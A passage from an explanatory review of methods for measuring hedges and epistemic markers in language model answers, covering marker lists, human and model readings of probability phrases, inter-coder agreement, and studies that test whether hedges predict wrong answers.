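- **Claim.** This suits comparisons with accuracy or intrinsic confidence best, since one sentence can contain a doubtful claim and a certain one. Someone first has to separate the claims, which adds work and errors.
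- **Whole answer.** This is enough to ask how many answers contain any warning, but one "might" in a long answer counts the same as a hedge on every claim.

The simplest score records whether a unit contains any hedge. It works well for short answers, where adjusting for length gives absurd results. GPT-5's answer "Most likely, glucose" has one hedge in three words, which is 33 per 100 words. For longer texts, hedges per 100 words is fairer than a raw count, because a model that writes twice as much has twice as many chances to hedge. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva exclude explanations of fewer than 20 words for this reason, and combine both kinds of marker into one score:

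net stance = (boosters − hedges) ÷ words × 100.

A positive net score means the text has more boosters than hedges. Some researchers may prefer to subtract boosters from hedges, which reverses the sign, so a paper should state which count it subtracts. An answer with five hedges and five boosters has a net score of zero, as does an answer with no markers. Reporting the two counts separately makes it possible to tell these cases apart.

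When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the dilemmas rewritten in the third person, the net score of the explanations rose by 0.082, or one extra booster or one fewer hedge in about 1,200 words. The explanations averaged a little over 90 words, so this is a change of about one marker in every thirteen explanations. Researchers can detect a shift this small in a large sample, but someone reading a single answer would hardly notice it.

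Researchers need a rule for sentences with two markers before they start counting. If the markers qualify different claims, as in "It was probably Anna, who definitely lived in Leeds", it is best to split the sentence. If they qualify the same claim, researchers can count the combination as its own category. Liu and Cohan instead told their models to use at most one marker per sentence, and dropped any sentence with more. This makes it easy to link a confidence score to a single marker, but it may remove some of the most doubtful claims, since "I think" followed by "I could be mistaken" expresses strong doubt. They found that models mostly used about one marker per sentence even without the instruction. Still, if every sentence had at least one marker, an average of 1.3 could mean that 30% of sentences had a second marker and would be dropped.

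A claim with no marker should stay in the data, with its own code for plain assertions. Questions such as "Would you like more detail?", greetings and instructions should not get this code, because they make no claim that a hedge could weaken.

### One paragraph, two lists

The following invented answer has 40 words in five sentences:

> The letter is likely from 1852. It is almost certain that Anna wrote it. The address seems to be in Leeds, but I am not certain. Her first husband died in 1860. The reply should be in the same archive.

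The table shows the results of applying the two published lists with the same formula. In the last column, a hedge is anything that makes a claim weaker than a plain assertion.

| Score | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Ulmer and colleagues | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 2 ("likely", "seems") | 1 ("not certain") | 5 ("likely", "almost certain", "seems", "not certain", "should") |
| Boosters | 0 | 3 ("likely", "almost certain", "should") | 0 |
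| Hedges per 100 words | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Net stance | −5.0 | +5.0 | −12.5 |
| Sentences with a hedge | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Any hedge in the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The same answer counts as hesitant under one list and confident under the other. Much of the gap comes from "likely", which is a hedge on the first list and a strengthener on the second. Ulmer and colleagues also class "good chance" and "better than even" as strengtheners, "about even" as neutral and "little chance" as a weakener, so their categories seem to separate high from low probabilities. "Likely" expresses a high probability, but a claim with "likely" is still weaker than the same claim with no marker. A finding that a model "mostly uses strengtheners" could therefore describe a model that mostly uses "likely".

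Neither list is complete. The first has no entry for "certain", so it misses both "almost certain" and "not certain". The second has "it seems that" and "seemingly" but not "seems" alone. Only the crudest score, whether the answer contains any hedge, is the same in all three columns.

### Checks before trusting a count

Reading a random sample of matches for each common marker shows how many are genuine. This check mattered for "reasonable" and the words checked with it, which occurred 0.16 to 0.43 times per 100 words. Counting them would have added more false hedges than the largest shift in net stance that van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured. Finding markers that the search missed requires reading a second sample, drawn from sentences with no matches. Both samples should include every model and type of text in the comparison, because a list that works for one model may miss markers that another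 uses.

At least two people should label the samples independently. Raw agreement between them can be misleading when hedges are rare. If two coders each mark five sentences out of 100 but choose entirely different ones, they still agree on 90 sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be very low despite high raw agreement when almost every case falls into one category. Two reviewers for van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas. One passed 99 and the other 95, and they agreed on 94. Chance agreement was 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941, so kappa was about −0.02 despite the 94% agreement. The sample had too few failures to test whether the reviewers could recognise one.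 A sample for hedge coding should therefore contain plenty of sentences with and without hedges, and a paper should report both raw agreement and kappa.

If a language model extracts the markers, a program can check that each extracted phrase occurs in the sentence before the researcher merges variants. Running the extraction twice on the same text shows how stable the output is. The researcher should also save the extracted markers, the prompt and the model's version, since nobody can repeat the extraction after the company withdraws the model.

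The last check is to repeat the analysis with a second list. A researcher who fixes both lists before seeing the results can't choose the one with the more interesting result. If one model hedges more than another on both lists, the finding probably doesn't depend on a few disputed words. If the order reverses, as the sign did for the letter from Leeds, the researcher should re-examine the words responsible before drawing a conclusion about the models.

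## Giving each expression a number

Counting markers can show that one model writes "likely" twice as often as another, but comparing "likely" with an accuracy of 70% or an intrinsic confidence of 0.85 requires a number for the word itself. Researchers get that number by asking people, by asking language models, or by checking how often answers that contain the word are correct. Published values for "likely" vary widely and include zero, 0.655, 0.72 and 0.997.

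### Surveys of human readers

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, trace this research to Sherman Kent of the CIA, who surveyed people about the probability phrases in intelligence reports. Psychologists later ran similar surveys. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) published an average for each phrase, and Beyth-Marom (1982) published a range. For "likely", the 1967 average was 0.72, and the middle half of the 1982 answers ran from 0.55 to 0.85 (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*). About a quarter of the 1982 respondents therefore took "likely" to mean 0.55 or less.

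Vogel and colleagues (2022) pooled the existing surveys in a meta-analysis. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses their averages for 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", which come with 95% confidence intervals. Those intervals show how precisely the surveys estimate each average, not how much readers differ. With thousands of ratings, the average for "likely" can have a very narrow interval even if a quarter of readers put the word below 0.55.

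An average can also be a number that few readers would choose. Mosteller and Youtz found that readers of "possible" split into two groups, one placing it near 0% and the other near 50%, so a value halfway between would misrepresent both. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) takes its eleven expressions from their benchmark.

The probability a phrase conveys depends on the event it describes as well as on the reader. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. When two events were equally common, people gave the phrase a higher probability for the one with worse consequences. A "possible" tumour may therefore sound more probable than an equally common "possible" rash, and a table that gives "possible" a single number cannot be right for both.

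Duan and colleagues still needed a single table, so they merged the three sources above with ratings by Wesson and Pulford (2009). They used averages where a study reported them, took the midpoint of each of Beyth-Marom's ranges, and rescaled Wesson and Pulford's seven-point ratings to 0–1. The merged table covers 115 markers. They gave "likely" a value of 0.655, lower than in either of the older surveys, and "very likely" 0.853.

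The merger produced some odd results. "Absolutely certain" has a value of 0.920, below plain "certain" at 0.962, probably because the ratings come from different studies with different scales. The value for "may", 0.495, is based on only 27 ratings, and "might" isn't in the table. A researcher who needs a number for "might" has to use the value for "may" or find another source.

### Rating whole sentences

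A table of markers can't assign a number to a sentence that contains no marker, or show how people read a combination such as "Perhaps Ken Noda was 20, but I can't say for sure". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* describes an alternative, which is to collect human ratings of whole sentences and then train a small model, called the mapper, to predict them.

Four language models wrote answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence. The researchers sampled 10,000 of the sentences and had five paid online workers rate each one from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounded, regardless of whether it was true. The plain assertion that Luce and Graham first met in South Carolina got ratings of 70, 75, 78, 80 and 85, so none of the raters thought it sounded completely certain.

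The number assigned to plain assertions matters because models write so many of them. Suppose 78% of a model's plain assertions are correct. A researcher who assigns them a confidence of 1 will find the model overconfident by 22 percentage points. If the researcher instead uses these raters' average of about 0.78, the same answers look perfectly calibrated.

This one sentence doesn't establish 0.78 as the general value, and the instructions may have lowered the ratings. They gave example scores of 100 for "There's no doubt", 60 for "I believe", 30 for "It might have been" and 0 for a refusal to answer. A rater who has just seen "There's no doubt" scored at 100 has a reason to score an unmarked sentence lower. The example for "might" also means that ratings of similar sentences partly reflect the researchers' own interpretation.

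The researchers then discarded most of the ratings. They identified workers who had followed the instruction to give refusals a 0, calculated those workers' average at each confidence level, and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of that average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, about a quarter. This filter removes careless answers, but also honest ones from people who read a phrase unusually. The researchers acknowledge in their discussion that either 30% or 70% would be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple".

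On the 1,622 sentences that kept at least three ratings, the mapper's mean squared error was 50.7, or a typical error of about 7 points. GPT-5, prompted to score the same sentences, had a typical error of about 13.5 points. The mapper had an advantage, since it learned from ratings collected under the same instructions and filtered the same way as those used to test it, while GPT-5's prompt included no example scores. The mapper was also much faster, taking 1.3 seconds on a job that took the prompted models around ten minutes.

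A second version of the mapper learned from fixed labels instead of human ratings, with every "high confidence" sentence labelled 1. Many sentences at that level are plain assertions, so this version learned to score them as nearly certain. It did slightly worse overall, with a typical error of about 9 points. But only 64 of the 1,622 test sentences were at the high level, so the test is a weak check of how well either version scores plain assertions.

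### Language models as readers

Yona and colleagues had a language model judge how decisive each claim sounded, and many later studies do the same. This is convenient, but it replaces a human's reading with a model's, and early language models were poor substitutes. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) found that words such as "maybe" had very little influence on GPT-2 and RoBERTa until further training taught them the meanings.

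Tang and colleagues compared newer models with people on 17 phrases. The human estimates came from an earlier survey of 123 people recruited through social media. The researchers collected 15 estimates per phrase from each model, using short texts that contained the phrase. GPT-3.5's estimates differed significantly from the human ones on 11 phrases, and GPT-4's on 12.

The differences were largest for phrases of moderate probability:

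| Phrase | Gap between the human and GPT-4 medians |
|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 0 points |
| "highly likely" | 0 points |
| "about even" | 0 points |
| "probable" | 10 points |
| "unlikely" | 10 points |
| "we doubt" | 10 points |
| "likely" | 15 points |

*When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* (Ballon, 2026), a news item from the researchers' university, reports that people read "likely" as a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often assigns it one close to four-fifths. The item covers the later journal version of the study and reports 13 mismatched phrases.

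A count of significant differences overstates the disagreement, since GPT-3.5's estimate for "probable" counts as a mismatch with a gap of only 5 points. Readers in Beyth-Marom's survey differed from one another by far more. The models also gave less varied answers than people, and in texts about a "he" or a "she" their estimates for some phrases were all the same. A model's answers can therefore be close to the average human reading without showing how much people disagree.

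The language of the prompt sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points when the researchers switched the prompt from English to Chinese, and GPT-3.5's moved by 65. All these models are now old, so the individual values are weak evidence about current ones, but anyone who uses a model as a judge can repeat the comparison.

Assigning a number to a hedge and choosing a hedge to fit a probability are separate skills. Tang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a list of 20 heights and asked whether the next one was "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" below 99. Twelve of the 20 were below 99, which suggests a probability of about 60%. GPT-4 did better than chance at such questions, but it often kept the same word when the probability changed. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* includes a related check in which each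 model converts words to numbers and numbers to words. If a model rates "likely" as 70 but chooses "possible" for an event with a probability of 70%, the numbers it assigns to hedges are a poor guide to how it uses them.

### A distribution for each phrase

One way to represent disagreement is to give each phrase a spread of values. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β:

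average reading = α ÷ (α + β)

concentration = α + β.

A higher concentration means readers agree more closely. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have a mean of 0.7, but their standard deviations are about 0.14 and 0.05. If Beta(7, 3) described how readers interpret "probably", many of them would put the word below 0.6, while hardly any would under Beta(70, 30).

The distributions in the paper, however, come from language models. For each phrase, one model writes 20 sentences by adding the phrase to statements such as "The restaurant serves delicious food". Three small models then score every sentence three times, and the researchers fit a Beta distribution to the resulting scores, of which there are up to 180. The spread therefore reflects differences between models, sentences and repeated runs. It might resemble the spread among human readers, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that.

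Yeh and colleagues compared the three models' scores with the human ratings from the sentence-mapper study and found a rank correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that the models rank sentences roughly as people do. It is weaker evidence that the values match, since adding ten points to every score would leave the correlation unchanged, and it doesn't test the spread. The prompt also included sample ratings from the same human dataset, so the check isn't fully independent.

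The same prompt tells the models to score a sentence towards 100 if it contains no hedging. Human raters gave the sentence about Luce and Graham 70 to 85, so this instruction may build in the assumption that a plain assertion sounds certain.

Yeh and colleagues chose the Beta distribution because it is a standard way to describe uncertainty about the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a statement is correct. They use the fitted curves to find hedges for rewriting a model's answers. A Beta distribution can have one peak between 0 and 1 or pile up at the two ends, but it can't have one peak near 0 and another near 0.5, the pattern Mosteller and Youtz found for "possible". Keeping the individual ratings would preserve both peaks.

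### Fitting values to right and wrong answers

Duan and colleagues first tested how well their human table predicts a model's mistakes. They gave each model a list of markers and told it to work some into its answer, then averaged the values of the markers it used:

uncertainty of an answer = (1 ÷ N) × sum over its N markers of (1 − value of the marker).

In one example, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered a medical question with "fairly confident" and "most likely". The human table gives these 0.76 and 0.85, so the uncertainty is the average of 0.24 and 0.15, or about 0.2. The answer was wrong, and the model gave conflicting answers when the researchers sampled the question repeatedly.

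Averaging follows older research in which listeners combined several probability terms into a middle value, but it can give a misleading value when one marker qualifies another. "Sure" has a value of 0.83 in the table, while the full phrase "I could be mistaken but I'm sure it's" has 0.64. The formula also can't score a plain assertion, because N is zero. The instruction to use markers avoids this problem in the experiment, but an ordinary transcript would contain many plain assertions.

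The human table did better than chance, by AUROC, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, it outperformed two standard methods, one based on token probabilities and the other on repeated sampling. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its AUROC was 0.41, which is below chance, because the model's wording tended to sound more confident when it was wrong.

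Duan and colleagues then replaced the human values with ones learned from the model's own results. Their method, VOCAL, looks for the marker values that minimise

loss = average over all answers of −[z × log(c) + (1 − z) × log(1 − c)],

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the average value of the markers in the answer. Confidence in a wrong answer is costly. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. For a marker that always appears alone, the best value is simply the share of its answers that are correct. If ten answers contain only "probably" and six of them are right, the loss is lowest at 0.6.

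VOCAL has little data on rare markers, so it adds a penalty that keeps similar markers close together. By default it measures similarity by shared three-part sequences, presumably of letters when the marker is a single word. This is a questionable guide to meaning, because "likely" shares "lik", "ike", "kel" and "ely" with "unlikely" but no sequence with "probable". The penalty would therefore pull two opposites together but not two near-synonyms.

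With 300 training questions from each dataset, the fitted values consistently outperformed the human table. The largest gain was for GPT-4o on GSM8K, where the AUROC rose from 0.41 to about 0.6. Reversing the human ranking would have given 0.59, so most of that gain may come from correcting the ranking's direction. In five of six comparisons, VOCAL also beat two methods that use token probabilities from a single answer. It was often competitive with methods that sample several answers, though some of those did better on trivia questions. Values learned from one model worked moderately well on others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on SciQ.

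### Why a fitted value is not a reading

The individual values are much stranger than the overall scores. The table below compares some of them with the human values. A dash means that Duan and colleagues list no value for that wording.

| Marker | Human table | GPT-4o, science | GPT-3.5, science | GPT-3.5, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 | 0.880 | – |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 | – | – |
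| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 | – | 0.997 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 | 0.720 | 0.908 |
| "not certain" | 0.400 | – | 0.960 | – |
| "not completely confident" | – | – | 0.760 | 0.003 |
| "might have" | – | 0.000 | – | – |

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and people attach different meanings to the same words, and their title suggests that "very likely" can mean "uncertain". But the same values could arise if GPT-4o uses "very likely" as a person would, for answers in which it has high confidence, and is overconfident about them. Deciding between these explanations requires a measure of the model's intrinsic confidence when it uses the phrase, which the fitting doesn't include.

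Some of the values are probably based on too little data. Eight of the 23 markers listed for GPT-4o, including "because", "can" and "very likely", have the same value, 0.355. The value for "think", 0.645, is as far above 0.5 as 0.355 is below it. This pattern would be expected if rare markers all started at 0.5 and had moved the same short distance when the fitting stopped. GPT-3.5's values for "not completely confident" are also hard to interpret as the phrase's meaning, since they go from 0.760 on science questions to 0.003 on medical ones.

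A fitted value describes the model's record on one set of questions, no matter how much data is available. Suppose a model writes "very likely" in 100 answers to hard questions and gets 40 right. The fitted value is about 0.4, and a program can use it to flag those answers for checking. A person who reads "very likely" still takes it to mean about 85%. If the model then gets 90 out of 100 easier questions right, the fitted value for those questions is about 0.9, but the person's reading stays the same.

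Fitting can therefore improve a model's calibration score without making its answers less misleading. Fitting suits a researcher who wants to detect errors automatically and has labelled answers from the same model on similar questions. A researcher who wants to find out whether the wording misleads people needs values assigned by human readers, preferably people like the model's users.

### Readings and reliance

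The number people give an expression doesn't show what they will do with an answer that contains it. Two people might both rate "probably" at 70, but one might accept every answer that contains the word while the other checks them all. The raters in the sentence study were told to ignore whether the sentences were true, and they had no decision to make.

In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested directly how hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" affect people's behaviour. According to Duan and colleagues, the experiment showed that the exact phrasing changes how much people trust and rely on a model. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* cites the same experiment, along with a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee, as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve users' accuracy as well as their trust. Reliability matters because a hedge can also change people's reliance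 for the worse, by making them reject a correct answer.

In an example invented by Ballon, a doctor writes that serious side effects of a vaccine are "unlikely", meaning a chance of 1% or 2%. An AI assistant rewrites her note to mention "a meaningful risk", and the patient hesitates to have the vaccine. But the doctor's own word could have caused a similar misunderstanding, because the average reading of "unlikely" in Duan and colleagues' human table is about 20%. Kejriwal, one of the researchers who compared the 17 phrases, suggests that AI systems ask what a vague word means or show a numerical range beside it. Writing "unlikely (1% to 2%)" would have made the doctor's meaning clear to the patient.

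## Testing hedges against correct and incorrect answers

The simplest way to test whether hedges warn of errors is to ask a model questions with known answers, sort the replies by whether they contain a hedge, and compare the error rates of the two groups. This doesn't require assigning a numerical value to each expression. If hedged replies are wrong more often, a hedge is a sign that an answer is more likely to be wrong. Its usefulness as a warning also depends on what share of the wrong replies contain a hedge.

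### Five models and 142 questions

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, ran this test on five open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers. One hypothesis was that a model still sounds confident when it is wrong. They told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and didn't mention uncertainty, so any hedges were the models' default wording.

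The 142 questions came from existing tests of trivia, geography, common misconceptions, medicine and law. Each had a clear form and an underspecified form with the same answer key. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The best reply to the second question is to ask which chief the user means. When questions were underspecified, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 39.1% of the time on clear questions and 52.0% of the time on underspecified ones.

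Two of the researchers coded the wording of each answer at one of three levels:

- Hedged answers contain expressions such as "I think" or "might".
- Qualified answers contain "likely" or "generally", or make a plain assertion.
- Assertive answers contain boosters such as "definitely".

The table below combines both forms of the questions and leaves out replies that gave no answer. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

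| Wording | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Qualified or assertive | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |
| All | 518 | 651 | 44.3% |

Hedged answers were clearly more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. But 390 of the 518 wrong answers (75.3%) had no hedge, so a user who checked only hedged answers would have missed them.

The AUROC of the three-level code was 0.56, barely better than guessing, mainly because so many answers sounded alike. In about 70% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, either both were hedged or neither was. Only the wrong answer was hedged in 22% of pairs, and only the right answer in 8%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.57 for hedges alone, and boosters were too rare to improve on this. Even if the models had never hedged a right answer, the AUROC would have reached only about 0.62, because most wrong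 answers would still have been unhedged, like the right ones.

The underspecified questions are a harder test because a model that answers one has to guess what the question is about. The models' wording seldom showed that they were guessing, and only 27 of the 471 answers to these questions named the assumed subject or mentioned the missing information. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to underspecified questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to clear ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

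Models also differ in how often they hedge. Among the five, the share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. A low share doesn't by itself make hedges useful, since a model that hedged every answer would have a share of zero. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a wider difference for claims models made from their own knowledge. A Qwen model wrote no hedge word in 67% of its answers, compared with 29% for a Llama model.

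### From a hedge to the odds of error

These five models were wrong in 44% of their answers, far more often than a good model is on everyday questions. To estimate what a hedge would mean from a more accurate model, it helps to work with odds, the number of wrong answers for each right one. Bayes' rule gives

odds of error after a hedge = odds of error before × (share of wrong answers with a hedge ÷ share of right answers with a hedge).

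The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about 2.2 (24.7 ÷ 11.1), and the absence of one multiplies them by about 0.85 (75.3 ÷ 88.9).

Suppose another model is wrong 10% of the time, so its odds of error are 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Without a hedge the odds are about 0.094, an error rate of 8.6%, so the absence of a hedge hardly changes the risk. After a hedge the odds are about 0.25, an error rate of 20%. That is double the original risk, but four out of five hedged answers are still right.

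Of 1,000 answers from this model, 100 would be wrong and about 125 would contain a hedge. A user who checked all the hedged answers would find 25 errors, about twice as many as in 125 answers chosen at random. The other 75 errors would be among the 875 answers without a hedge.

This calculation assumes that the more accurate model hedges the same shares of its wrong and right answers. The shares already differ between the two forms of the questions:

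| Shares taken from | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Factor for a hedge | Error rate with a hedge | Error rate without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 24.7% | 11.1% | 2.2 | 20% | 8.6% |
| Clear questions | 22.3% | 8.2% | 2.7 | 23% | 8.6% |
| Underspecified questions | 27.3% | 16.4% | 1.7 | 16% | 8.8% |

*The last two columns are for a model that is wrong 10% of the time.*

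A more accurate model could fall outside this range in either direction. If most of its remaining errors were outdated claims that it strongly favours, such as Jupiter having the most known moons, it would rarely hedge them and the factor would be lower. If it had become more accurate partly by learning what it doesn't know, the factor could be higher. Measuring the factor directly takes many questions, because accurate models make few errors. If 25 of 100 wrong answers contained hedges, the 95% confidence interval for that share would still run from about 18% to 34%.

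Sadi and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.45, which compares hedged answers with unhedged ones and adjusts for differences between questions and between models. The factor of 2.2 compares hedged answers with all answers, without that adjustment.

### How the answers were coded

The coding of the wording is the weakest part of the study. On the first attempt the two coders' kappa was only 0.498, so they disagreed about many answers. They reread the registered definitions and coded the wording again, as their plan allowed, and then agreed on all 359 responses that both had coded. Complete agreement on such a subtle judgement suggests that they had settled on a simple rule, such as looking for particular words, and another pair of coders could have settled on a different rule.

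Close agreement between coders doesn't guarantee correct labels. The two coders agreed closely on which replies were correct, with a kappa of 0.853, but both had marked many replies that only asked for clarification as wrong, although their own rules said to count these as abstentions. One of these replies began "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". The researchers found the mistake before the analysis and changed 247 labels. If these replies had stayed in the data as errors, hedges could have looked like a better warning of wrong answers than they were.

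The middle level also groups plain assertions with "likely". But "likely" weakens a claim, so some of the 75.3% of wrong answers without a recorded hedge may contain one. If answers with "likely" are wrong more often than plain assertions, separating the two would raise the AUROC. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that their middle level includes weak hedges.

Fourteen of the questions were also faulty because they referred to answer options that the models never saw. The models answered even the clear versions of these questions wrongly 91.8% of the time. Without them, the error rate for clear questions drops from 39.1% to 34.1%. The instruction to be concise may also have discouraged hedges, which add words. Fixing these problems probably wouldn't turn an AUROC of 0.56 into a strong result, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

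### Marker confidence as accuracy

Combining all hedges in one category could hide useful differences between them. Perhaps a model is usually right when it writes "probably" and usually wrong when it writes "possibly". Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, therefore examined markers one at a time and defined the confidence of each as

marker confidence = correct answers that contain the marker ÷ all answers that contain the marker.

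If a model writes "fairly certain" in 200 answers and 150 are right, the marker's confidence is 0.75, regardless of how people would read the phrase. VOCAL would fit the same value if the marker always appeared alone. Liu and colleagues argue that markers can be useful even if a model uses them differently from people, as long as it uses them consistently.

The researchers tested consistency on seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and several versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They used seven datasets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, covering general knowledge, common sense, school maths, medicine and law. They prompted each model to give its answer with exactly one epistemic marker, and treated answers without a marker as a separate category.

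They calculated each marker's confidence on one set of questions and used it to predict accuracy on another. Their seven metrics are easier to follow side by side:

| Metric | What it measures | Average over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| I-AvgECE | Calibration error when the marker values come from the same dataset | 8.2% |
| C-AvgECE | Calibration error when the marker values come from a different dataset | 17.7% |
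| NumECE | Calibration error of percentages that the model states itself | 16.6% |
| I-AvgCV | How much different markers vary in accuracy within a dataset, relative to their average | 19.8% |
| C-AvgCV | How much the same marker varies in accuracy between datasets, relative to its average | 23.4% |
| MRC | Agreement between datasets on the order of the markers, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation | 0.21 |
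| MAC | Correlation, across datasets, between a marker's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy | 0.76 |

When the markers' values came from the same dataset, the markers were better calibrated than stated percentages for all of the seven models except GPT-4o. When the values came from a different dataset, the markers' calibration error more than doubled, and percentages did better for six of the seven models. A researcher who finds that "fairly certain" means 75% on medical questions therefore can't rely on that value for legal ones.

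The low calibration error within a dataset is weaker evidence that the markers are informative than it looks, because giving every marker the model's average accuracy would also bring the error close to zero. Measuring how much accuracy varies between markers avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues did this using only markers with at least 100 uses, to reduce chance variation. Accuracy varied by 12% between markers within a dataset and by 24% for the same marker between datasets, so the dataset mattered more than the marker for predicting whether an answer was right.

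Part of the variation between datasets follows from the odds calculation. If a hedge always multiplies the odds of error by 2.2, then 80% of hedged answers are right on easy questions, where the model is wrong 10% of the time, but only 40% are right on harder questions, where it is wrong 40% of the time. The hedge carries the same information in both cases, but its marker confidence halves. Liu and colleagues treat the high correlation between a marker's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy as a sign that the models lack a robust understanding of markers, but this correlation would also appear if the models used every marker consistently on datasets of different difficulty.

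Differences in difficulty can't explain the unstable order, however. If "probably" always raised the odds of error less than "possibly", answers with "probably" would be right more often on every dataset. The markers would keep the same order, and agreement between datasets would be close to 1 instead of 0.21. Chance doesn't explain much of the instability either, since agreement was still 0.21 for markers with at least 100 uses. Still, the markers differ so little in accuracy that a small change can reorder them. These models' markers most likely fall into a few broad groups at best, without a fine scale from "possibly" to "probably".

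More accurate models were more consistent. Across the seven models, agreement on the order correlated at 0.75 with overall accuracy. Agreement was 0.37 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.11 for Mistral 7B. Seven models is a small sample, but the correlation is a reason to repeat the test on current models before applying the result to them.

Liu and colleagues also expected some markers to have an accuracy close to zero, which would show that the models can express strong doubt. Only 4 of 49 combinations of model and dataset had a marker with an accuracy below 10%. But this expectation doesn't suit their yes-or-no questions. A model that only guesses gets about half of them right, so even its most doubtful marker should have an accuracy of about 50%.

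### Hedges, percentages and token probabilities

A much more favourable result comes from Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, who compared three signals of confidence on 80 models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. A single prompt asked for a short step-by-step explanation, the letter of the chosen option and a percentage for confidence. It also told the model to hedge if it was uncertain, so all three signals came from the same reply:

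- **Hedges.** A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, read the reply with the percentage removed and scored how certain it sounded, from 0 to 1.
- **Percentages.** The researchers used the number that the model stated.
- **Token probabilities.** They took the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Averaged over the 80 models, hedges did about 10% better than the second-best signal on both AUROC and ECE. Results for individual models show where the advantage came from. This selection gives the AUROC of each signal:

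| Model | Accuracy | Hedges | Percentages | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25% | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 235B with reasoning | 88% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

For the weakest models, hedges seemed to work well, while percentages and token probabilities were close to useless. For the strongest models, hedges and percentages were about equally good. Much of the average advantage of hedges therefore comes from small models, and Tao and colleagues doubt that it reflects better hedging. They found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to give such replies low confidence scores. Many of the replies were wrong, so the low scores were useful warnings,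 but they reflected badly formed replies rather than hedging.

The judge could also have detected some wrong answers. It was given the question and the whole explanation, and it answered 79% of the same test correctly as one of the 80 models tested. The researchers told it to score only how certain the reply sounded, but a model that can answer the question correctly may still give a lower score to a reply that argues for a wrong answer. They checked the judge on sentences such as "their boss owns a blue car", which nobody can verify, so the check shows whether it ranks hedges sensibly but not whether errors affect its scores.

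Token probabilities probably scored low because the geometric mean covers the whole explanation, in which the option letter is only one token. A fluent explanation of a wrong choice can therefore have a high mean. For GPT-4.1, token probabilities had a lower ECE than hedges (0.074 against 0.166), though they ranked its answers less well.

Tao and colleagues also tested repeated sampling on some Qwen3 models, comparing each answer with ten new ones. For the 32B model, sampling had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for hedges. For the 0.6B model, hedges did better, with 0.76 compared with 0.63 for sampling, though this may again reflect badly formed replies.

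### Why the verdicts differ

Taken at face value, these studies support opposite conclusions. Hedges barely separate right from wrong answers in the first, don't transfer between subjects in the second and beat the alternatives in the third. The researchers tested different things:

| Work | Hedging | Task | Who or what scored the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadi and colleagues | Unprompted | Short factual answers | Two people, at three levels |
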